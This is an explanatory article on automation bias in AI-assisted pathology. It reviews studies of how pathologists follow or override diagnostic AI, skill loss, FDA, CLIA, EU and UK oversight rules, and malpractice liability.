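The researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one method of DNA sequencing requires. They counted the AI's advice as harmful when someone's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and the person's final estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, good advice moved someone from the wrong side to the correct one.

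By this measure, bad advice changed more verdicts than good advice did, even though the AI reduced the average error. For example, if 22% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist might first estimate 15%, see an AI estimate of 35% and settle on 27%. The error would shrink from seven points to five, but the revised estimate would be on the wrong side of the threshold.

When people were right and the AI was wrong, they must have switched to a wrong estimate more than 7% of the time, because the 560 estimates behind that figure include many where the AI was right or the person was already wrong. But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Someone who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 28% two weeks later, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI.

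There were 19 of these reversals with time pressure and 19 without it. Their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points against 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied widely, and with only 19 cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were rushed.

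### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far someone moves towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the AI and 1 if they adopted its estimate.

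The ratio is unreliable when the pathologist's first estimate is close to the AI's. If both are 40%, the formula divides by zero. If the pathologist starts at 40%, the AI estimates 41% and the pathologist ends on 45%, the weight is 5 for only a five-point move. Rosbach and colleagues therefore divided the size of the pathologist's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the AI's figure, which always gives a result between 0 and 1. This version also gives 0.5 in the first example, but it ignores direction. A pathologist who started at 40%, saw the AI's 60% and moved down to 35% would score 0.17, which looks like mild agreement.

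On this version, the average was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. Participants with more experience relied on the AI less. The fitted difference between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15 was nearly 0.2, though only two participants had under five years. Participants who had felt confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

Rosbach and colleagues treat the movement towards the AI's figure as anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number one has seen, whether or not it is right. But following good advice is not a bias, and the weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice was good. In the first example, the weight is 0.5 whatever the true figure is, but moving from 40% to 50% cuts the error from 15 points to five if the true figure is 55% and raises it from five points to 15 if the true figure is 35%.

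How much weight the advice deserves depends on how accurate it is. If the pathologist's and the AI's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is:

ideal weight = (pathologist's typical error)² ÷ [(pathologist's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

A pathologist who is as accurate as the AI should move halfway towards its estimate. If the pathologist is typically 15 points out and the AI five, the pathologist should move 90% of the way, so moving only halfway means trusting the AI too little.

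A better test is whether people give good advice more weight than bad, and the participants did. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could partly tell good advice from bad, although they still moved towards the bad. These weights may overstate that ability. When the AI was closer to the truth, their first estimate was often unusually poor, so a second attempt would probably have been more accurate, and closer to the AI's figure, even without advice.

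### Accepting wrong diagnoses

A pathologist choosing between two diagnoses has to either accept or reject the AI's answer. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) reports the liver-cancer experiment mentioned earlier, in which 11 pathologists distinguished the two most common types on 80 slides. When the AI was right, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high as without it. When it was wrong, their odds fell to a quarter of what they were without it. For a slide that a pathologist would normally get right 90% of the time, that means about 97% with correct advice and 69% with incorrect advice. The effect held for specialists as well as trainees.

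A much larger trial shows that bad advice may rarely matter when the AI is very accurate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong on 15 cases, and the pathologists adopted its wrong answer in 93 of their 120 readings of those cases (78%).

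In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The pathologist had been right unaided in only 34 of the 120 readings, and switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those. This harm affected 0.2% of all 5,264 readings made with AI, but 35% of those in which the pathologist had shown the ability to correct the AI. The second figure is the better measure of human checking, though it is imprecise because it comes from only 34 readings.

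Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight French pathologists to read 115 biopsies, mostly from the larynx, with and without AI. The categories ranged from normal tissue through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (precancerous changes) to invasive cancer. When using AI, the pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of cancer biopsies. The AI had been wrong in 19 of those 35, and in five of the 19 the same pathologist had found the cancer without AI.

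Two less experienced pathologists accepted the AI's diagnosis of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia, which could seriously delay treatment. A head and neck specialist also followed the AI, but diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. These are only a few readings, and the AI prevented more misses than it caused. Without it, the pathologists had missed about 54 of the 312.

Experiments in radiology also suggest that experience helps, but the size of the benefit varies between them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had invented but attributed to an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct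 to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, an error rate at which few hospitals would keep using a real product.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller effect in nine readers of brain scans. False alarms from the AI reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 19 to seven out of 30, but very experienced readers still rated 19 as unremarkable.

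Wrong advice may be hardest to notice when it supports a mistake the pathologist has already made. In an earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues examined this form of confirmation bias, apparently using the same 28 people and tumour-cell estimates. When someone's first estimate was wrong, and the AI's was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of it, the AI's figure influenced the final answer more than the person's own did. When the AI's figure was further away, the two had about equal influence. People were more confident after the AI had agreed with them, averaging 3.9 out of 5 against 3.2.

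The evidence on influence is weak, because when two estimates are close together it is hard to tell which one the final answer follows. The researchers also picked the close cases partly by whether the final answer was wrong in the same direction. But the confidence scores suggest a problem for second reading. When the pathologist and the AI make the same error, there is no disagreement to trigger a review, and the AI's agreement may also make the pathologist less likely to ask a colleague.

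### Rejecting correct advice

Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *iSight*, gave eight pathologists, four of them residents, 200 images of tissue stained by immunohistochemistry. For each image, the pathologists recorded how strong the stain was, where in the cell it appeared and what share of cells it marked. They then saw the AI's answers and could change their own.

On the 100 images that had reference labels, the AI did better than the pathologists on all three questions, and seeing its answers helped them only a little. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 56% on the share of cells marked, from 68% to 70% on location, and from 57% to 60% on strength. The AI alone scored 68%, 79% and 70%. When pathologists disagreed with the AI on these images, they adopted its answer in only 221 of 820 cases (27%). If they had always adopted it, their accuracy would have risen four to five times as much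 as it did.

The gap may partly reflect the labels. The AI had learned from about ten million images in the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection of stained tissue, and the 100 test images came from the same collection. It could easily have learned the atlas's way of scoring, which the pathologists may reasonably have thought wrong. The other 100 images had no reference labels, so they can't show whether the labels contributed to the gap.

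The lung trial is less open to this objection, and it found the same problem. Pathologists using the AI gave 438 wrong diagnoses, and in 344 of them the AI had displayed the right answer. In 324 of those 344, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI and was not persuaded by the AI's correct answer. The pathologists overruled the AI 371 times and were right in 26 of those cases.

These results count against the belief that a pathologist working with AI is more accurate than either alone. Syrnioti and colleagues described this belief as "generally accepted" in 2024. Four of the experiments allow this comparison.

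| Experiment | Task | Pathologists alone | AI alone | Pathologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiani and colleagues | Telling two liver cancers apart | 90% | 84% | 91% |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | Recognising invasive cancer, mostly in the larynx | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Leiby and colleagues | Judging the share of cells stained | 52% | 68% | 56% |
| Guo and colleagues | Four kinds of lung diagnosis | 83% | 98% | 92% |

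The combination did better than the AI alone when the pathologists were at least as accurate as the AI, although the gain in the liver study could be due to chance. It did worse when the AI was much more accurate than the pathologists. This is because, on a question with two possible answers, pathologists improve on the AI only if they are right more than half the time when they overrule it. That gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate, because fewer of its answers are wrong.

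These results don't justify removing the pathologist whenever an AI scores higher. All four experiments used a short list of possible answers, and none of the lists included lymphoma or a badly taken sample. Pathologists may be much better than the AI at noticing when no option fits. Total accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so a pathologist who prevented a few disastrous errors but added many trivial ones would appear to be making things worse.

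### Loss of skill

Pathologists can correct an AI only if they can still diagnose without one. Le Quesne doubts he would have become as skilled if he had trained with a tool that gave an accurate list of possible diagnoses for every case. He imagines "a lucky last generation of skilled morphologists" who can spot when AI has made a mistake. He suggests that one generation may be enough, because AI may have stopped making mistakes by the time it retires.

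That would be a good outcome, but it depends on the AI improving faster than the skill disappears. The skill may also be rarer than he implies. In the lung trial, unaided pathologists were right in only 34 of the 120 readings the AI got wrong, so even today's pathologists would have missed most of that AI's errors.

Syrnioti and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists who only ever read with AI may also gradually get worse at reading without it, and they say it is widely accepted that trainees still need traditional training. This is sensible opinion, not a research finding. The pathology experiments described here compare the same people with and without AI over a few weeks, which is too short to show a lasting decline. No one seems to have measured pathologists' unaided accuracy before and after months or years of routine AI use.

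The best-known direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight polyps on the live video. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 also done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were very experienced.

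The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods could explain the drop. Even if AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have searched less carefully when the usual prompts were missing, which would be bad for patients but probably easier to reverse.

The finding may not carry over to pathology, either. A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to spot a polyp while moving the camera, whereas a pathologist can go back over a slide. And because none of the doctors was a beginner, the study doesn't show whether trainees who always use AI would learn the skill. Still, it makes the worry about experienced pathologists plausible enough to test. A department could have its pathologists read a set of slides without AI before introducing it, then read comparable sets, also without AI,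 every six months afterwards. A department that had not introduced AI could do the same for comparison.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the display. This kind of comparison can show which set-up gives the best scores at the time. To find out which one teaches trainees best, researchers would have to train a separate group with each set-up for months and then test all the groups without AI.

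### Keeping reviewers alert

The most popular remedy is to make pathologists record their own diagnosis first, as in second reading. This protects their first impression from the AI's influence, but it may also make them defend what they have written. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

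The pathologists in the iSight study also recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may be one reason they changed so few answers. Recording a diagnosis first therefore seems most useful when the AI is no better than the pathologist. With a more accurate AI, it could cause more errors than it prevents unless disagreements automatically go to someone else or to another test.

Another option is to show how confident the AI is. In the French study, the AI displayed a percentage and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. All six cancers that both the AI and a pathologist missed carried a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists followed the AI, although they had received a written guide and a tutorial by video call. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert, which would be harder to overlook.

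Alerts can produce too many false alarms. In the lung trial, Guo and colleagues did not show the pathologists the AI's confidence, but they later sorted the cases by it. All 15 of the AI's mistakes were among the 242 cases where it was least confident. An alert on every one of those cases would have been a false alarm 227 times, and pathologists would probably have learned to dismiss it. A stricter cut-off might work better. Showing pathologists when the AI was more confident could also have helped. It made no mistakes on those 416 cases, yet the pathologists using it still got about 6% of their readings wrong.

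General information about the AI seems to do little to help people catch its mistakes. *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022), the online experiment mentioned earlier, found that information about the AI's accuracy and workings made no clear difference. The 116 pathologists and students graded 12 prostate biopsies, and AI advice raised their accuracy from 87% to 92%. CAP Today noted that the researchers had recruited people through an open Facebook group without checking their credentials. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammograms, likewise found no significant difference between four groups given different messages meant to shape their attitude to AI. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but neither gives a hospital much reason to rely on a warning or a leaflet.

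Planted test cases are more promising, though the evidence for them comes mainly from outside pathology. A laboratory would occasionally show a pathologist a deliberately wrong AI result on an old slide with a known diagnosis, then reveal the test. This could help because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A good AI's errors are rare, so a pathologist may be less alert to them in daily work than in an experiment.

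In pathology, researchers have planted errors to measure alertness. Rosbach and colleagues cite a test in which experts labelling dividing cells failed to reject a significant number of deliberately false labels. It is unknown whether regular tests would make pathologists more alert. They would be a crude way to assess individuals, because a pathologist who caught 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The laboratory would also have to keep planted results out of real patients' records.

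Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for loss of skill, but if the AI improves accuracy, patients whose slides are used for practice could get worse diagnoses. A department could avoid this by having trainees write a full diagnosis and then running the AI before sign-out. Trainees would get practice and prompt feedback, and patients would still benefit from the AI. Trainees might stick to their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study did, but a supervising pathologist who has not yet committed to a diagnosis could settle disagreements between the trainee and the AI.

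## What the rules require and who is liable

American regulators have addressed over-reliance on two prostate AI tools by making it a condition of sale that the pathologist reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Most other rules put a qualified person in charge but do not specify when that person should see the output or how often anyone should check that the software still works.

### Two prostate tools

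A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States must state the software's intended use, which covers what it is for, who may use it and with what equipment. The FDA judges the company's evidence against that statement, and the company may not promote the software for any other use.

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of the agency's decision summary, sets out the procedure for using it. The software processes each slide in the background after the laboratory scans it. The pathologist examines the whole slide and makes or defers a diagnosis before activating the software's output. If the software has found something suspicious, it marks the single point most likely to be cancer, and a pathologist who had not seen cancer looks at the slide again.

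Ibex's Galen Second Read reached the market in January 2025 by the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, in this case Paige Prostate. The FDA (2025) cleared it for a narrower intended use, only in cases that a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign.

| | Paige Prostate | Galen Second Read |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Any prostate needle biopsy | Only those first diagnosed as benign |
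| When the pathologist may see the output | After diagnosing or deferring each slide | After diagnosing the whole case as benign |
| Output for a suspicious slide | One marked point | A score and a heatmap |
| Output for other slides | A "not suspicious" message | None |
| Scanner | One Philips model | The same Philips model |

Suppose a man's biopsy fills 12 slides. With Paige Prostate, the pathologist can see the AI's result for the first slide before reading the second, so it may influence how they read the other 11. Galen Second Read avoids this because the pathologist has to finish the case first. But if the pathologist finds a small, low-grade cancer on the third slide, the case is no longer benign, so the software cannot flag a more dangerous cancer they missed on the ninth.

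The Galen summary is unclear about who re-examines a flagged slide. Most of it says "the pathologist" does, but one passage describes a flag as a recommendation for "a second pathologist review". A colleague who has not yet committed to a diagnosis might be more willing to change the original one.

Both companies had to test pathologists with and without the software. In Paige's study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, and their sensitivity rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points with no clear change in specificity. Ibex's 12 pathologists gained 3.5 points of sensitivity but lost 3.2 points of specificity. Before seeing the software's flags, they had called 113 readings benign when the slide showed cancer or a suspicious area. After seeing them, they corrected 41 of these readings but also changed 36 correct benign diagnoses to wrong ones. One pathologist corrected eight of nine misses,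 while two corrected none. In its submission, Ibex told the FDA that laboratories could use extra stains to rule out false alarms.

The order of reading comes from the two products' instructions. eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, the federal rule for this class of device, requires companies to describe the software as an adjunct to a complete standard evaluation of the slide. They must also name the intended users, recommend training and list situations in which the software may fail. The rule doesn't require the pathologist to read first, so a company with good evidence could seek permission for concurrent reading. It also doesn't set an interval for rechecking performance.

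Reading the slide first would be of little use with some newer products that give a prognosis, because a pathologist who doubts a prognosis cannot settle the matter by looking at the slide again. In May 2026 the FDA cleared one such product, ArteraAI Breast, which its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record classes as software for breast cancer prognosis.

### When a hospital departs from the instructions

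The intended use restricts the company more than the doctor. American law generally lets doctors use an authorised device in other ways, but they can't rely on the FDA's evidence to support that use and may have to defend their choice in court.

Practice at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston goes beyond simple second reading. In *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert 2025), the department's chair calls its Ibex software "a 'second look' quality assurance tool", but the software also sorts slides overnight by their likelihood of cancer. One prostate specialist looks first at the slides it rates medium or high, so that she can order extra stains before a late-morning deadline, and reads every slide later. She estimates that the software's sorting has halved the time she spends on sorting, though diagnosis takes as long as before.

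This is pre-sorting, which the intended use of Galen Second Read does not cover. It seems fairly safe, since someone still reads every slide, but the hospital has to rely on its own testing. It ran the prostate software on 318 archived slides, and none of the 104 with cancer received a low rating. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The department has also made its own training rules, which are more specific than any of the FDA's. Residents get no access to the AI, and surgical pathology fellows get it after six months, once their supervisors know how well they can read slides without it.

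### American laboratory law

The FDA regulates products, while the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) regulate laboratories. CLIA is clearer about who makes the diagnosis. With few exceptions, a qualified pathologist must sign every tissue report, and the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorise any electronic signature. These rules were not written with AI in mind, but a pathologist who signs out a biopsy that nobody has looked at can hardly claim to have examined it. Clearing tissue slides without a human reading them would therefore probably require changing the regulations, or at least interpreting them more loosely.

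CLIA is much more detailed about cervical smears. It limits a cytotechnologist to 100 slides a day and requires laboratories to have at least 10% of negative smears read again. The agency that enforces it also announced that, from March 2026, laboratories would need a separate certificate for each place where staff read digital cytology images remotely. CLIA sets no comparable numbers for AI that reads tissue.

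A laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test as instructed must verify that the test performs as claimed. If the laboratory changes the test or builds its own, it must establish the test's performance itself, which takes more work. CLIA also requires laboratories to check accuracy twice a year for any test without an outside proficiency scheme. It isn't clear whether this requirement covers software that only advises a pathologist, because the "test" might be the pathologist's whole examination.

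The rules are less certain for laboratories that build their own AI. For decades the FDA claimed authority to regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself, but mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in regulation. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services and not devices, and the FDA withdrew it that September. The tests therefore remain regulated mainly under CLIA.

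The ruling gives some AI more freedom than other AI. A hospital that writes a model and uses it only for its own patients can argue that the model is part of a laboratory service, but a company that sells the same model to other hospitals is selling a device. The ruling left the status of cases in between unclear, such as when a hospital buys a general model and adapts it.

### The College's checklists

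Many American laboratories meet their CLIA obligations by passing College of American Pathologists inspections, so the College's checklists can matter as much as the federal text. The College's *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) announced a new edition of the checklists with updates on digital pathology. According to Newitt in CAP TODAY, the College drew a team from three of its councils to revise the requirements. The team wanted rules that fitted current practice and could accommodate developments it expected soon.

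The College already had general requirements for testing new methods. *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* (Furtado, Ikemura and colleagues) considered how these apply to machine learning in molecular cancer tests. Guidance specific to machine learning has been slower to arrive. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) reported that laboratories had no formal guidelines for checking such systems and offered interim recommendations. In December 2025 the College's AI committee was still writing a broader guide, which it planned to submit to a journal in 2026.

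Committee members nevertheless told Albert that laboratories should fully validate a tool before using it, even if the FDA has cleared it. They also agreed that laboratories should keep monitoring the tool, but not on how often. The committee's chair, Matthew Hanna, said the University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on software that measures immunohistochemical stains and monthly checks on several models. It aims to test the models against a standard set of cases with known answers at least every six months.

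Hanna pointed out that some failures are easy to spot. If a new records system sends a model data in the wrong format, almost every result may be wrong. A slow change in staining or in the mix of patients is harder to detect, and a pathologist who sees an occasional bad result may attribute it to a difficult case.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) has applied since May 2022. It puts software that diagnoses cancer in the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent assessor must approve it before sale, though manufacturers of some older products have until the end of 2028. As in the United States, the manufacturer defines the intended purpose and the user. The manufacturer must also state any special training or qualifications the user needs and update a safety report at least once a year. These duties cover the product's performance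 across all customers, so a problem with one hospital's scanner could go unnoticed in the manufacturer's averages.

The EU's AI Act deals with supervision more directly. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A hospital using such AI would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

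But the Act doesn't specify whether a pathologist should read before, with or after the AI. When AI identifies a person from biometric data at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but it sets no similar rule for a cancer diagnosis. A hospital could probably satisfy Article 14 with either second reading or concurrent reading, and perhaps even with sampling audits, although it would be hard to argue that an audit lets anyone override a result that nobody has seen.

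These requirements do not yet bind a laboratory using a diagnostic device. The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the Act in which the requirements apply directly. A duty to give staff adequate knowledge of AI has applied since February 2025, though the Commission has proposed softening it.

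Britain has left the EU system but still accepts many products approved under it. Its own device regulations derive from European rules that predate this kind of AI, and they leave the pathologist's role largely to employers and professional bodies. In its position statement, the Royal College of Pathologists (2023) said AI could transform how pathologists work and help them make diagnoses. In its 2026 evidence to the House of Lords, the College was more definite about AI's limits, saying that a full diagnostic report requires a human expert. Neither document is legally binding, but a court might consider them when deciding what a competent pathologist would do.

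| | Who oversees | At what point | Training | Rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for this class | Users named by the company | Not fixed by the rule, but after a first diagnosis for the two prostate tools | Company must recommend it | No interval |
| CLIA | The pathologist who signs the report | Before signing, with no rule on when to see AI output | Professional qualifications, nothing specific to AI | Twice a year for some tests, unclear for AI that only advises |
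| College of American Pathologists' AI committee | Pathologist and laboratory | No general order | Left largely to the laboratory | Continuing, with no agreed interval |
| IVDR | Users named by the manufacturer | Set by the intended purpose | Manufacturer must state special needs | Yearly safety report by the manufacturer |
| AI Act, not yet in application for devices | People the hospital assigns | While the AI is in use | Necessary competence and training | Monitoring, with no fixed interval for the hospital |
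| Royal College of Pathologists | A human expert | No fixed order | No fixed course | No fixed interval |

### Where the professional bodies agree

The Digital Pathology Association, whose members include companies as well as pathologists, published the most detailed of the recent statements, *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that laboratories test scanners and AI separately, because if a combined test fails, the laboratory may not know whether the scanner produced poor images or the model misread good ones. It also calls for tests in real working conditions and a clear description of each model's limits.

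In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, Allerton (2026) interviewed the lead author, Nathan Silberman, who said that the evidence a tool needs should depend on its risk. A tool that highlights areas of a slide needs a different level of evidence from one that reaches diagnostic conclusions independently. Silberman also said that pathologists' oversight must remain central and that laboratories should use AI only for its intended purpose. The last recommendation is stricter than American law and, read literally, would discourage uses such as Galveston's sorting.

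The association is less strict about scanners. The FDA has authorised both prostate tools for use with one Philips scanner model. Laboratories with another make would otherwise have to repeat much of the testing, but Silberman and colleagues would accept a concordance study, which checks whether the AI gives the same results when different scanners process the same slides. This is sensible if the study includes enough difficult slides, because a model could give matching results on thousands of obvious cases and still give different results on the small cancers that matter most.

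The College of American Pathologists put the pathologist's position more bluntly in a February 2026 statement to a congressional subcommittee, reported by CAP Today: "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." The College also argued that AI in pathology performs best when it gives pathologists added information. In the lung trial by Guo and colleagues, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the pathologists using it. With its line about predictions and diagnoses, the College assumes the answer to an empirical question, though a legislator could still have good reasons to keep a pathologist in charge.

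*Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, a position statement from ADLM, a laboratory medicine association, stresses that safety depends on how people develop, introduce and oversee AI tools in clinical practice. This places part of the responsibility on the laboratory as an organisation, whereas the College's slogan focuses on the individual doctor.

All of them call for human oversight, and the pathology bodies also call for local testing. The two American bodies' agreement is less independent than it seems, because Hanna, Liron Pantanowitz and Anil Parwani helped write both the College's 2024 paper and the association's statement. Pantanowitz also advises Ibex. The two documents should not count as independent opinions, though sharing authors doesn't make their advice wrong, and few people have this expertise.

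The harder questions of supervision remain largely open. "Central" oversight could mean that a pathologist reads every slide, or that a pathologist sets the cut-off and audits the slides that the AI clears. Silberman and colleagues offer frameworks for when AI may "replace or augment existing diagnostic approaches", including in cancer diagnosis. That phrase leaves more room for autonomy than the College's slogan does, although replacing a diagnostic method need not mean removing the pathologist. The principles that Silberman described also leave open whether the pathologist should diagnose first and who should decide when the pathologist and the AI disagree.

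### Negligence and defective products

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can usually bring one of two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the pathologist or the hospital fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused the harm. English courts generally accept a decision that a responsible body of doctors would have supported, if that opinion stands up to logical analysis. Most American courts also ask what competent doctors in the same specialty would have done.

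In a product liability claim against the manufacturer, the patient has to show that the product was defective, for example because of a bad design or a missing warning. American manufacturers can often answer that they warned the doctor, who was then responsible for protecting the patient. The FDA's fuller approval process can protect a company from claims under state law, but 510(k) clearance, which Galen Second Read received, usually doesn't. Courts have been slow to decide whether software is a "product".

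Pathologists are unusually exposed to having their work re-examined, because laboratories keep the slides. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women had developed cervical cancer after cytoscreeners reported their smears as negative. Experts re-examined the smears and disagreed about some of what they saw. The English Court of Appeal still upheld the finding of negligence, because a competent screener could not have been confident that the smears were normal. AI software can create another lasting record by storing what it flagged and when the pathologist opened the result, and a lawyer may later ask for both.

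### Following wrong advice

Suppose a prostate core contains six odd-looking glands. The pathologist considers ordering a stain for basal cells, sees that the AI has flagged nothing, and reports the core as benign, but the glands turn out to be cancer.

The AI's agreement would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. Ibex's intended use rules out relying on the software to exclude cancer, and Paige's requires a complete standard evaluation alongside the AI's. The court would ask whether a competent pathologist would have ordered the stain, and that standard could change. If most departments come to skip the stain whenever a well-tested AI is negative, a pathologist who does the same will be following ordinary practice, but one who skips it before then has less protection.

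The claim against the company would also be difficult. A product that detects 95% of cancers will miss 5%, so a single miss does not prove a defect. The patient would have a better case if the software were much less accurate than the company had stated, or if the company knew it failed on crushed tissue and had not warned anyone. Even then, the company could argue that the pathologist should have caught the mistake.

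Mock jurors seem to give doctors little credit for agreeing with an AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the radiologist had used no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 65.2% in the cancer case. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, the figures were 50.0% and 63.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

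### Overriding correct advice

Now suppose the AI flags the six glands, but the pathologist decides they are harmless and doesn't order a stain. The software's advice was right, so the patient's claim is against the pathologist or the hospital.

Bernstein and colleagues' participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist had missed it. In that case, 72.9% sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 78.7% over the cancer. The scan and the harm were the same as before, but the AI's correct answer made the radiologist's mistake seem less excusable. Some such mistakes may still have been reasonable judgements at the time.

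The pathologist's best reply would be that most flags are false alarms. In Ibex's other study, of 347 cases first diagnosed as benign, the software flagged 80.8% of those that in fact contained cancer or a suspicious area. It also flagged 53.1% of those that did not, partly because one false alarm on any slide counts against the whole case. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 such cases contain a missed cancer or suspicious area:

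correct flags = 30 × 0.808 = 24

false flags = 970 × 0.531 = 515

Only about one flagged case in 22 would then be a real miss. A juror who hears that "the computer found it" will probably imagine much better odds. Bernstein and colleagues also gave some participants the AI's error rates, which made them more sympathetic to the radiologist in some comparisons. A court would be sensible to hear such figures, but it would need the rates for cases like the patient's, not just an overall average.

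Fear of a claim could also lead pathologists to order a stain for every flag, which is the safest course for them, but in this example that means extra tests in 539 cases to settle 24. A department can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which flags need a stain or a colleague's opinion, and by having the pathologist record a short reason for rejecting the others. The record would help an honest pathologist in court, and the laboratory could audit it.

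The order of reading may matter to jurors too. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, participants considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. About three-quarters sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's output available, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the output. If this holds for pathologists, second reading offers some legal protection that concurrent reading doesn't, which would give hospitals a reason to choose it apart from accuracy.

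An older experiment outside image reading suggests that jurors also care whether the doctor gave standard care. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor choosing a cancer patient's drug dose with AI advice. The patient came to harm whichever dose the doctor chose. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their view of the doctor.

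These experiments are useful but limited evidence. The participants read short stories online, without opposing expert witnesses, a judge's directions or discussion with other jurors. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and judges decide clinical negligence cases in England. None of the three experiments concerned a pathologist. Jurors might be harsher on a doctor who had the tissue itself, or more forgiving if they saw how often experts disagree about the same slide.

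### Signing a case nobody read

In the third case, the AI clears the prostate core, no one looks at it, and a pathologist's name goes on the report. An ordinary negligence claim depends on whether a competent reader would have missed the cancer. Because no one read this core, the patient's lawyers would ask who decided that no one needed to.

For American tissue biopsies, the CLIA signature rule would make this very hard to defend, and in some states breaking a safety regulation can itself establish negligence. The two prostate tools' intended-use statements would be further evidence against the pathologist. Cervical smears were different because the FDA had expressly allowed AutoPap to clear some of them without a person reading them.

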